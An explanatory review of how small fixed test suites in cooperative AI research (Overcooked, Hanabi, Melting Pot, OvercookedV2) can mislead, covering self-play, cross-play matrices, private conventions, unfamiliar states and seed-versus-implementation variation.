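# How small fixed test suites mislead conclusions about cooperative and social AI

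## The games, the agents and the claim being tested

Cooperative AI is a field of research on computer programs, called agents, that have to work with people or other programs. Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence about agents comes from a small number of games. In Overcooked, two cooks make soup in a simulated kitchen. Hanabi is a card game that all the players win or lose together. Melting Pot is a collection of small simulated worlds for two to sixteen players, whose interests may agree, conflict or partly agree.

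In a common kind of study, researchers train an agent, test it in five small kitchens with one kind of partner, and report a high average score. Readers come away believing that the agent "can cooperate with people", which is a claim about every person it might meet and every place where they might meet. Generalizing this far from five floor plans and one kind of partner is sometimes reasonable, but it requires an argument beyond the score itself.

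Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, put the number of papers on Overcooked play with unfamiliar partners at over 700, almost all of which focus on varying the partners, not the kitchen. Even careful work can be read too broadly. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, recruited 114 people and found that their agent scored higher with them than agents from three rival methods did. The title does not mention that all of this play took place in five kitchens where the agents had trained.

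### How each game works

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the research version of Overcooked from the commercial video game of the same name. Two players stand in a kitchen drawn on a grid. To make a soup they put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps while it cooks, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving hatch. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. Carroll and colleagues let each game run for 400 steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups. Their five layouts (floor plans) became the standard set:

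| Layout | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players share one small space and easily bump into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for a different part of the job |
| Coordination Ring | The players have to get past each other on the way between two opposite corners |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across the counter beats carrying them around it, which is easy to miss |

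Details differ from paper to paper. Strouse and colleagues used tomatoes instead of onions, ran games for 540 steps and counted deliveries instead of points, so readers must convert their results before comparing them with those of Carroll and colleagues.

Hanabi is hard for another reason. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared information tokens on a hint. A hint names one colour or rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand, as in "your first and third cards are red". The team regains a token when it discards a card or completes a stack. A team that makes three wrong plays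 scores zero. Otherwise it gets a point for every card on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25. Much of the earlier research gave failed teams credit for the cards they had already played, and Bard and colleagues' experiments suggest that this scoring choice matters a good deal when the partners are strangers.

There are too few hint tokens to identify every card, so good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. If a teammate uses a token to tell you that one of your cards is red, they probably mean that you can play it now. Bard and colleagues point out that beginners make this kind of inference in their first game.

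Melting Pot differs in supplying the other players as well as the world. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) define a scenario as a substrate plus a background population. The substrate is the world's map, objects, physics and rules. The designers train the background players in advance to behave in particular ways. The agents under test are called focal players. Their developers may train them in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background players, and the agents do not learn during the test. The main score is the average reward per focal player, excluding the background players' rewards.

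Scenarios come in two main modes. In resident mode, the focal players are the majority, and the test shows whether their way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar players join. In visitor mode, the background players are the majority, and a focal player often has to notice how they behave and adapt. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail a game with both modes, Allelopathic Harvest, in which sixteen players plant and eat berries in three colours. Berries of a colour ripen faster the more of the field that colour fills, so everybody gains if the whole field turns one colour, but each player earns 2 points for a berry of their favourite colour and only 1 for any other. In one visitor scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve background players who plant green, and the sensible choice is to plant green too. In a resident scenario,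 two background players who plant red or green join fourteen focal players.

Another mode, universalization, fills every seat with copies of a single agent. It doesn't test generalization, because the agent meets no strangers, but it reveals agents that have learned one specialised job and depend on others to do the rest.

Rewards in Melting Pot vary enormously between substrates, so its designers rescale them for each scenario, giving the worst agent 0 and the best 1. They intend an agent that acts at random to set the bottom of the scale and an "exploiter", trained directly on the test scenario, to set the top. But in one of the suite's cooking scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues found that the random agent beat every trained one. The background cooks were competent, and the random agent stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered. A team score also depends on the partner's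 ability, so interpreting it requires knowing how well the partner would have done with an agent that contributed nothing.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to language models. In Concordia, the models act by writing text, and a "game master" determines what happens next. Concordia keeps the substrates, the background players and both the resident and visitor modes.

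### Self-play and the habits it breeds

Most of the agents in these games learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the score. Each agent needs a partner to train with, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of itself. Researchers call training this way self-play. They also use the term for tests in which an agent plays with its own copy or with partners from its own training.

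Self-play has produced champions at chess, Go and poker, but the reason it works in those games does not apply to teamwork. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's unexpected move can only help a well-prepared player. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for a shared payoff of 8, but the person makes a different choice than it expected and both get 1.

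*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two strangers in separate rooms, each facing the same ten levers. Each pulls one lever. If they pull the same one, they are both paid, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9.

An agent in self-play controls both rooms. It soon learns that matching on a lever worth 1 scores highest, and it settles on one of the nine such levers, say the fourth. A second agent, trained from a different random seed (the number that sets off the random choices in training), may settle on the seventh. Each agent scores a perfect 1.0 with itself, but the two score 0 together. If every run settles on one of the nine levers by chance, two separately trained agents match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Two sensible strangers would both pull the 0.9 lever, since it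 is the only one that stands out without a prior agreement, but self-play will never pick it because it is worth less.

"Always the fourth lever" is a convention, an arbitrary shared habit that works only if both partners follow it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes conventions as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Agents in other games have formed similar conventions. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues usually expected traffic to run in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and stood waiting beside it while their human partner filled the other. In Hanabi, Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour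 hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was safe to discard, and another that used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. These two agents would probably misread each other's hints.

Experienced Hanabi players rely heavily on conventions, and hints taken literally carry too little information for a top score. Conventions become a problem when they come out of one training run and nobody else can guess them.

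Researchers test how much an agent depends on private habits through cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together. The runs usually use the same method with different seeds. The self-play/cross-play gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score. For the lever game, it is 1.0 minus 0.11, or 0.89. Fukushima and Puphal note that researchers can tell from such a drop that a convention existed, but not what it was or where in the game the agents used it.

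Researchers describe their goals with two further terms, which papers use loosely. Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting. Hu and colleagues use the term more strictly, for partners built by separate designers who can agree in advance on a learning method but cannot compare the resulting agents, like rival carmakers whose self-driving cars have to share a road. Ad hoc teamwork is a broader and older idea. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, define it as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. The teammates can come from anywhere and may be people, and the agent often gets some time to learn about them during play. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) dates the idea to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005, with a formal definition by Stone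 and colleagues in 2010.

Hu and colleagues keep the two problems apart, while Strouse and colleagues treat the names as synonyms, so readers can infer very little from the label on a result about who the partners were. An agent can succeed in the strict zero-shot sense and still play hopelessly with a person, because the person was not trained by the same learning method.

### Ways to train an agent out of private conventions

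Most of the alternatives to self-play change who the agent practises with. In population training, a group of agents learn by playing with one another, and some versions replace the weakest agents with altered copies of the best. Strouse and colleagues observe that the agents tend to converge on one style of play, which leaves them little better off than self-play agents. Their own method, fictitious co-play, trains a set of partners separately by self-play, saves an untrained, a half-trained and a finished version of each, and then trains a new agent to do well with all of these frozen partners. The partners vary in their conventions because each was trained from a different random seed, and in skill because they were saved at different stages of training.

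Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together and trained a model to copy the recorded moves (behavioural cloning). They then trained an agent as a best response to that model, meaning the policy that scores highest with it as a partner. In the test, a second model, trained on recordings they had set aside, stood in for a real person as the human proxy.

The remaining two methods limit the meanings that agents can attach to moves. Other-play, from Hu and colleagues, has the agent practise with a copy of itself that sees the game under shuffled labels, such as renumbered levers or swapped card colours, so a code tied to a particular label doesn't help. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes how to train an agent to interpret earlier moves as if a fixed policy with no codes had made them. A hint of "red" then means only that the card is red, whereas self-play agents might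 use a secret code such as the paper's example, "hinting red means play the second card". Repeating off-belief learning, with each new agent building on the last, gradually reintroduces conventions.

Other-play also shows how hard it is to define the strict version of the problem. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) formalised it as a game in which the players share a learning algorithm but have no common names for actions or observations. They proved that other-play is not optimal in this game, because it can produce several equally good policies that are incompatible with each other. Adding a tie-breaking rule makes it optimal, but zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that the formal game does not capture the aim.

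### The claim, written out

A policy is the rule by which a player picks actions. Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy, $\rho$ for a partner's, and $m$ for an environment such as one kitchen. Let $S(\pi,\rho;m)$ be the score the two can expect together in that environment. Zhang and colleagues train their agent to maximise, in slightly different notation,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M},\;\rho\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[S(\pi,\rho;m)\big]$$

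Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a distribution of partners and $\mathcal{M}$ a distribution of environments. The expression averages over many games, each played with a partner and in a kitchen drawn at random from all those the agent might meet. It also describes what a test should establish. The claim "This agent can cooperate with people" means that $J$ is high when $\mathcal{P}$ is the human population, or at least the people who will use the agent, and $\mathcal{M}$ covers the places where they will use it. Smith and colleagues define cooperative intelligence in much the same way, as the ability to achieve goals both in a wide range of environments and with a wide range of co-players, and they count only goals that bring mutual gains.

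Nobody can compute $J$. What a suite with $K$ layouts and $L$ partners delivers is an average over a sample:

$$\hat{J}(\pi)=\frac{1}{KL}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{L}S(\pi,\rho_l;m_k)$$

In the standard Overcooked test, $K$ is 5 and $L$ can be as low as 1. A self-play test pairs $\pi$ with itself, so the claim no longer involves $\mathcal{P}$.

Playing more games does not change this. Carroll and colleagues averaged over 100 games, which gives a precise value of $S$ for one pair in one kitchen but adds no new partners or kitchens. They also trained a separate agent for each of their five layouts, so $\pi$ refers to a different agent in each. A good average over the five is evidence about the training method, but no evidence that a single agent can play well in all five. And because $J$ is an average, it can be high even if the agent scores nothing with some group of partners. Anyone responsible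 for the worst case should look at the lowest scores as well as the mean.

### How the sample can mislead

A suite's average can misrepresent $J$ because the sample is too small, the agent or its developers have tuned to the suite, or the suite's partners and kitchens are unlike those in the intended use.

In the lever game, testing a self-play agent with one separately trained partner gives a score of 0 eight times in nine and a perfect 1 otherwise, while the true average is 0.11. With five such partners, there is still a 55 per cent chance that all of them fail, and otherwise the average is at least 0.2. Small samples of partners can mislead in Overcooked too. Zhang and colleagues looked at a set of self-play agents in one corner of Coordination Ring and found that some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. A tester who drew only one partner from that set would see only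 one direction. Ten partners are better than one, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports results with ten held-out artificial partners in seven layouts. But its error bars describe variation between evaluation seeds, not how far the result would move with another ten partners or another seven layouts.

Tuning can happen in training, when an agent practises on the same layouts it will later be tested on. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this can conceal. They trained agents with five established methods, separately on each standard layout, and then tested them on 100 held-out, computer-generated layouts, where the methods failed. Nobody had designed those agents to switch layouts, and the result does not contradict the claims their makers tested. But it shows that a good score in Counter Circuit does not establish a general ability to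 cook with a partner.

Developers can also do the tuning themselves, by keeping whichever version of an agent scores best. Strouse and colleagues report that they used play with "held-out" artificial partners to choose which agents to test with people. The agents had never trained with those partners, but once the scores had been used to choose the agents, they were no longer an unbiased measure of how good the chosen agents were. The study with people served as the fresh test. Agapiou and colleagues were stricter with Melting Pot. They adjusted their agents using training results and did not use the generalization score.

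A test suite can also be large and unused during development, yet still test the wrong thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from an Overcooked kitchen that stocks both onions and tomatoes. Onion soup takes fewer moves there, so every partner trained for points makes it, and a fictitious co-play agent that has practised with those partners expects nothing else. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it. The example is constructed, so it does not tell us how often real users have such preferences. But a tester could add a thousand more partners trained for points and never see the failure, because they would all make onion soup. Likewise, adding kitchens does not prevent tuning to the test if the developers can practise in the new ones too.

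### What researchers knew early on

Bard and colleagues already recognised this problem in 2019, when they split the Hanabi challenge into self-play and ad hoc teams. They wrote that a policy with a high self-play score "is of little use if it must be followed exactly by teammates". To test ad hoc play, they proposed that the tester keep a held-out pool of partners with diverse strategies, either hand-written or learned. The agent sees ten games that a partner has played with copies of itself, then joins for one game, after which the tester wipes the agent's memory. The tester repeats this at least 1,000 times for each held-out team, using at least 100 different sets of sample games.

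The proposal also makes two smaller recommendations that are easy to overlook and take little work. The first is to publish the partners' self-play scores beside the agent's, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak agent or weak partners. The second is to publish a table of how the partners score with each other. If they all score well together, they share one convention, and the size of the pool is little evidence of its variety.

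Bard and colleagues expected shared pools of partners to become available to everyone, but they could not supply a varied pool themselves. The hand-written Hanabi programs of the time were incompatible with their software. When they tried to pair one of these programs with a learned agent, the program crashed because the agent made moves that the program's author had assumed no teammate would make.

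Two years later Leibo and colleagues built Melting Pot, mainly to measure generalization, and supplied more than 80 scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues raised that to over 250, on more than 50 substrates. They also warned that without such measurement, researchers risk "fooling ourselves into thinking we have made progress" while their agents overfit to one another. The first results supported this warning. In two of the coordination substrates, some agents trained to maximise the group's reward did as well in self-play as their selfish counterparts, but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had trained only with cooperators, and the background players exploited them.

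Melting Pot tests only half of the claim, however. The agents know the substrate from training, so a test scenario draws new players from $\mathcal{P}$ but keeps the physical part of $\mathcal{M}$ unchanged. Agapiou and colleagues say that the suite tests generalization along social dimensions and mostly not along physical ones. Overcooked research has also moved toward testing social generalization. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) pairs each agent with partners from rival training methods as well as from its own, which is a harder test than ordinary cross-play, but it uses the same five layouts from 2019.

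## Pairing separately trained agents, and what a drop in score means

Cross-play requires neither human players nor a pool of outside partners. The tester has each of several separately trained agents play with every other and with its own copy, and enters the average scores in a square table, the cross-play matrix. Write $S_{ij}$ for the score when agent $i$ takes the first seat and agent $j$ the second. With $N$ agents, the self-play and cross-play scores are

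$$\overline{SP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}S_{ii},\qquad \overline{XP}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}S_{ij}$$

The diagonal of the matrix gives the self-play score, and all the other cells give the cross-play score.

Training takes almost all of the computing time. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) needed more than 40 hours on one graphics processor to train a two-player Hanabi agent, but could play 5,000 test games in about a quarter of a second. At that rate, training ten agents would take over 400 hours, while playing 5,000 games for each of the 100 cells in the pairing table would take less than half a minute.

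Testing each pair takes so little compute that there is no reason to leave any out. The whole matrix of scores is worth publishing, since an average of 100 can hide pairs that score zero.

With ten agents, the 90 cells off the diagonal also contain less information than 90 independent measurements would, because one weak agent affects 18 of them. Forkel and colleagues point out that papers commonly make the mistake of computing the standard error as if all these cells were independent. Their own estimate uses each agent in only one pair, so ten agents yield five independent measurements.

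### The Hanabi scores of 2020

Hu and colleagues used the matrix to show how much a self-play score can leave out. They trained twelve Hanabi agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds per design, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The first method was the Simplified Action Decoder, at the time the strongest reinforcement learning method for the game. The second added Other-Play, the third added an extra task of predicting whether a card could be played or discarded, and the fourth added both.

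| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The methods' self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, but their cross-play scores differ by almost 20 of the 25 possible points. The prediction task helped more than Other-Play did, although it doesn't vary the partner. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged the agents to act on what they actually knew about their cards.

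The last column shows how much one agent can change the average. Leaving out a single agent raises the average for the prediction task from 17.65 to 21.09, so that agent must have averaged about half a point with the other eleven, which scored well with one another. The group trained with Other-Play alone also had one agent that scored poorly with the rest. With both additions, even the worst agent averaged about 20.

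Hu and colleagues also examined the failed pairs. One agent trained with the base method hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read the hint as "play your second card". Other-Play shuffles the colours during training, which prevents codes that depend on a specific colour. A code in which a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card" still works after shuffling, and the worst partner in the Other-Play group had learned that code.

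### Three causes of a drop

Incompatible codes clearly caused some of the trouble in Hanabi, but a low cross-play score does not prove that they did. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, distinguish three causes:

- Poor training: some agents never learned to play well with anyone.
- Unfamiliar states: the agents play well, but a new partner leads them into situations that never came up in their own training.
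- Incompatible conventions: each agent knows the situation and has a clear idea of what to do, but the two ideas conflict.

Forkel and colleagues illustrate incompatible conventions with a small game from *Off-Belief Learning*. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. Either player can also opt out for 1 point. Pairs trained in self-play settle on a code for the light and score 10 every time, but some settle on "on means cat" and others on the reverse. When Alice uses one code and Bob the other, he is always wrong and they score −10. If the two codes are equally common, the average over many random pairings is 0, whereas showing the animal would earn 7 with any sensible partner. More experience of the light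 would not help Bob, because he has already seen it on and off many times and learned a definite meaning for each.

Gessler and colleagues changed this game so that it needs no code. In their Button Game, Alice presses one of $N$ buttons, which lights one of $2N$ bulbs in front of Bob. If she presses button $a$, bulb $2a$ lights for a cat and bulb $2a+1$ for a dog. An even-numbered bulb therefore means a cat and an odd-numbered bulb means a dog, whichever button Alice presses.

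Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play. Every pair scored perfectly, but the agents failed when they swapped partners. Suppose one Bob has trained with an Alice who always presses button 3. He has learned that bulb 6 means a cat and bulb 7 a dog, and he has never seen any other bulb lit. When a new Alice presses button 5, bulb 10 or 11 lights up, and he can only guess. The researchers then trained another Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw every bulb in training and scored perfectly with all the Alices.

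Both games produce a matrix with high scores on the diagonal and much lower scores elsewhere, so the matrix cannot show whether conventions or unfamiliar states caused the drop. (Poor training is easier to spot because it lowers the diagonal too.) To tell these two causes apart, a tester has to train the agents on many more situations, without giving them any chance to agree on a code, and see whether the gap closes.

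### The same question in Overcooked

Gessler and colleagues did this in the five original kitchens. They already had reason to suspect that unfamiliar states were a problem. When they tried the public demonstration agents from Carroll and colleagues' project, leaving plates on several counters was enough to make them fail, even in Cramped Room. Some stood still in a corner, and others kept putting an onion down and picking it up.

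For each kitchen, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play, in which every game begins from the layout's usual starting position, and ten by "state-augmented" self-play. For the augmented agents, the researchers first had every pair among the ten play together and saved every tenth state of those games. Each agent then practised with a copy of itself, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state. The researchers repeated this cycle ten times during training and gave both groups the same total amount of practice. The augmented agents therefore got used to the awkward situations that arise with unfamiliar partners, without ever training with such a partner. In the test, each pair played 500 games.

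| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Ordinary: gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Augmented: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

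(Rounding explains the gap of 8 in Forced Coordination.)

Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages had almost no gap to begin with, so they could not distinguish these two methods. In Forced Coordination, the augmented training removed nearly all of the gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the gap in Overcooked, and that the game is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

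With augmented agents, the gap between self-play and cross-play was still 71 points in Coordination Ring, 60 per cent of the original gap, and 44 points in Counter Circuit. The gap in Coordination Ring stayed large partly because self-play improved too. Half of the augmented agents still scored around 200 to 220 with their own copies, while some had discovered faster routines worth about 300. If an agent earns 300 with its copy and 210 with a slower partner, the pair shows a gap of 90 even when the two coordinate perfectly. Cross-play scores in Coordination Ring more than doubled, from 96 to 198, close to the 214 that the ordinary agents scored with their own copies. In Counter Circuit they rose from 59 to 140, against an ordinary self-play score of 163. No pair of augmented agents failed completely in either kitchen.

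*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* trains an agent with partners that have learned to avoid certain states and so have had to find other ways of doing the job. In Coordination Ring, ten agents trained this way averaged 333 in self-play and 316 in cross-play. Separately trained agents can evidently work fast in this kitchen and still be compatible, so the 71-point gap is not a sign that the floor plan makes conflict unavoidable. The results for Counter Circuit are less clear, because the same method left a gap of 78 (246 against 168). The researchers also tuned their method for each kitchen, which probably raised these scores somewhat.

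Like Gessler and colleagues, they trained ten ordinary self-play agents per kitchen with the JaxMARL software library, but their gaps were larger: 66 versus 2 in Cramped Room, 246 versus 118 in Coordination Ring, 190 versus 61 in Forced Coordination and 126 versus 104 in Counter Circuit. The size of a gap evidently depends a good deal on the training setup, so developers of a new method need to train their own baseline rather than copy one from another paper.

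The same results show why ranking methods by the gap alone is misleading. In Forced Coordination, one population method had a gap of only 5, but it scored just 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play, or about two soups a game. State blocking had a gap of 33 but scored 160 in cross-play.

Gessler and colleagues' diagnosis is more convincing than their verdict on the benchmark. Unfamiliar states seem to explain most of the complete failures between ordinary agents, which makes a high cross-play score in these kitchens weak evidence that an agent can handle someone else's conventions. One weakness of the experiment is that all ten augmented agents drew on the same pool of saved states, which may have nudged them toward the same habits even though they never trained together. People also create unfamiliar states, as the plates on the counters showed, and an agent that freezes in a corner can't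 help them. Overcooked is therefore still a reasonable test of whether an agent copes with such states, as long as researchers claim no more than that.

### Hidden recipes and a random element

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to be a game that wide experience alone could not solve. It has several ingredients and draws a recipe at random, either only at the start or again after each delivery. A block in the kitchen displays the recipe, but each cook can see only a limited distance, so in many layouts only one of them can read it. The designers can also randomize the starting positions and deduct 20 points for a wrong dish, which is how teams end up with negative scores.

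The random element matters as much as the limited view. In the original game, the cooks always start in the same places and every move has a fixed result. Two cooks who had trained together could each memorise a list of 400 moves and play it back without looking. If the list has the first cook pick up an onion at step 57, the onion will be there, because the previous 56 steps always go the same way. Restricting what these cooks can see therefore makes no difference. With a random recipe, the right move at step 57 depends on the recipe, which neither cook could know in advance. If only one of them can see it, the other has to find out from their partner.

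Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of kitchen around this problem, each in a simple and a more complex version. Grounded Coordination works like the cat-and-dog game, but with soup recipes. The cook who sees the recipe can signal it with a private code, such as placing an onion on a particular counter, or give up points to press a button that reveals it. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but the game shows whether a delivery was correct, so two cooks who have never played together can work out a code as they play. Demo Cook has neither a button nor feedback, so the informed cook has to start making the right dish and rely on the other to infer the recipe from that.

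They again trained ten agents per method and tested each pair over 500 games. The table gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | State-augmented | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
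| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

State augmentation, which had worked well in Forced Coordination, left a large gap in most of these kitchens. Recordings of the games show that the self-play agents used private codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, so they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish with a partner they hadn't trained with. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, however, augmentation cut the gap from 138 to 54, so unfamiliar states seem to have caused much of the gap there.

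Fictitious co-play had the smallest gap in all six kitchens, but mostly because it scored poorly in self-play. It also had the lowest cross-play score in both Demo Cook kitchens. Gessler and colleagues note that they gave it a fairly small population of partners, and that a larger one might have helped. Other-Play needs someone to specify which labels it may shuffle. The researchers chose the recipe ingredients, so its results also depend on that choice.

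It therefore matters which of the six kitchens a paper uses. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) extends Other-Play with a signal of where the partner is attending. It tests this only in the simple Demo Cook kitchen and leaves the others to future work. Demo Cook is the only kitchen where augmented starting states removed most of the gap, so a better score there could come from handling unfamiliar states better and doesn't show that the agents communicate better.

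Gessler and colleagues expected the new kitchens to require fundamentally new algorithms. In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues solved most of the problem with general-purpose language models (*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*). They asked a model to write a program that plays the game, gave it up to two hours to test versions in self-play, and told it to submit the one most likely to work with a stranger's program. They ran this six times per model. In cross-play, the programs from Claude Fable 5.1 had average scores between 130 and 218 in the six kitchens, all above the best earlier score in the table, 112.

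Programs written by the same model are not independent in the way that separately seeded agents are, because they share everything the model learned in training. To address this, Chirra and colleagues worded the instructions differently for each run and paired programs from different models. These mixed pairs still did better than any earlier method. They also asked the models what they knew about the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and no model could reproduce a floor plan exactly. In two kitchens the researchers designed themselves, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play agents.

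The instructions made a large difference. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for the highest self-play score, the more capable models produced programs with larger gaps.

### Are different seeds different enough?

Even if separate designers agreed on a method, as in strict zero-shot coordination, they would write their own code and choose their own networks and settings. A test that varies only the seed doesn't account for these differences.

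There is evidence that network design and training settings can greatly affect cross-play scores. In Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiment, Other-Play agents with the simplest networks worked together almost perfectly, but cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated. Forkel and colleagues found an even larger effect from changing the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. They trained ordinary self-play agents with a coefficient of 0.01 or 0.05, then tested them with each agent always taking its most likely action. In two-player Hanabi, the higher coefficient raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores barely differed (24.51 and 24.48). With four players, it raised the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10. Two teams could therefore honestly report opposite findings about "self-play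 in Hanabi" because one used a lower coefficient.

Forkel and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised form of learning, a high enough coefficient leads every run to the same policy, though not necessarily a good one. If the penalty for showing the animal in the cat-and-dog game is 8 points instead of 3, showing it still earns a net 2 points, but agents trained with a high coefficient opt out for 1. In Yokai, a cooperative card game in which players must track what their partner knows, the gap closed only when the coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

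Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, directly tested the assumption about seeds for Other-Play in Yokai. They built 22 implementations on top of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These differed in network type and depth, entropy coefficient, learning-rate schedule, weight initialization and several other details that earlier research had found to affect performance. They trained eight seeds of each, 176 agents in all, taking up to nine hours per agent. They dropped the eleven implementations that scored below 5 in self-play so that they would not mistake incompetent agents for incompatible ones.

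For two implementations $k$ and $m$ with $n$ seeds each, they averaged the scores of all the mixed pairs:

$$C_{km}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}XP(\pi_{k,i},\pi_{m,j})$$

Here $\pi_{k,i}$ is the agent from implementation $k$ with seed $i$, and $XP$ is the average score of a pair over both seatings. The cross-implementation score is the mean of $C_{km}$ over all pairs of different implementations. If code details matter, this score should be lower than the ordinary cross-play score within each implementation.

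Agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 together (95 per cent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Wolski and colleagues conclude that, for Other-Play, the usual test with different seeds is a reasonable proxy for the more demanding test with different implementations.

This finding is useful to anyone with a small budget, but it has limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. They tested one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method, and their confidence intervals do not rule out a difference of a few per cent. A single team wrote all the implementations, so the study does not cover the case where two teams interpret the description of Other-Play differently and, for example, shuffle different labels. Dropping half of the implementations seems fair, since a designer is unlikely to release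 an agent that cannot play, but it restricts the finding to competent agents. The finding also does not apply to ordinary self-play, where the entropy coefficient alone can determine whether cross-play succeeds.

One of the eleven implementations also shows the danger of using very few seeds. Three of its eight agents were much weaker than the rest, so a tester who trained only three or four might have ended up with mostly weak agents or with no weak ones.

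Even if seeds are a fair substitute for separate implementations, all the partners come from one method. Chirra and colleagues call cross-play between seeds necessary but not sufficient for coordination with strangers, and their Hanabi results show how far it can fall short as a test. They paired agents with bots trained on human games and with Will-Hanabi, a program that follows human players' conventions.

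| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play between seeds | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a high entropy coefficient | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |

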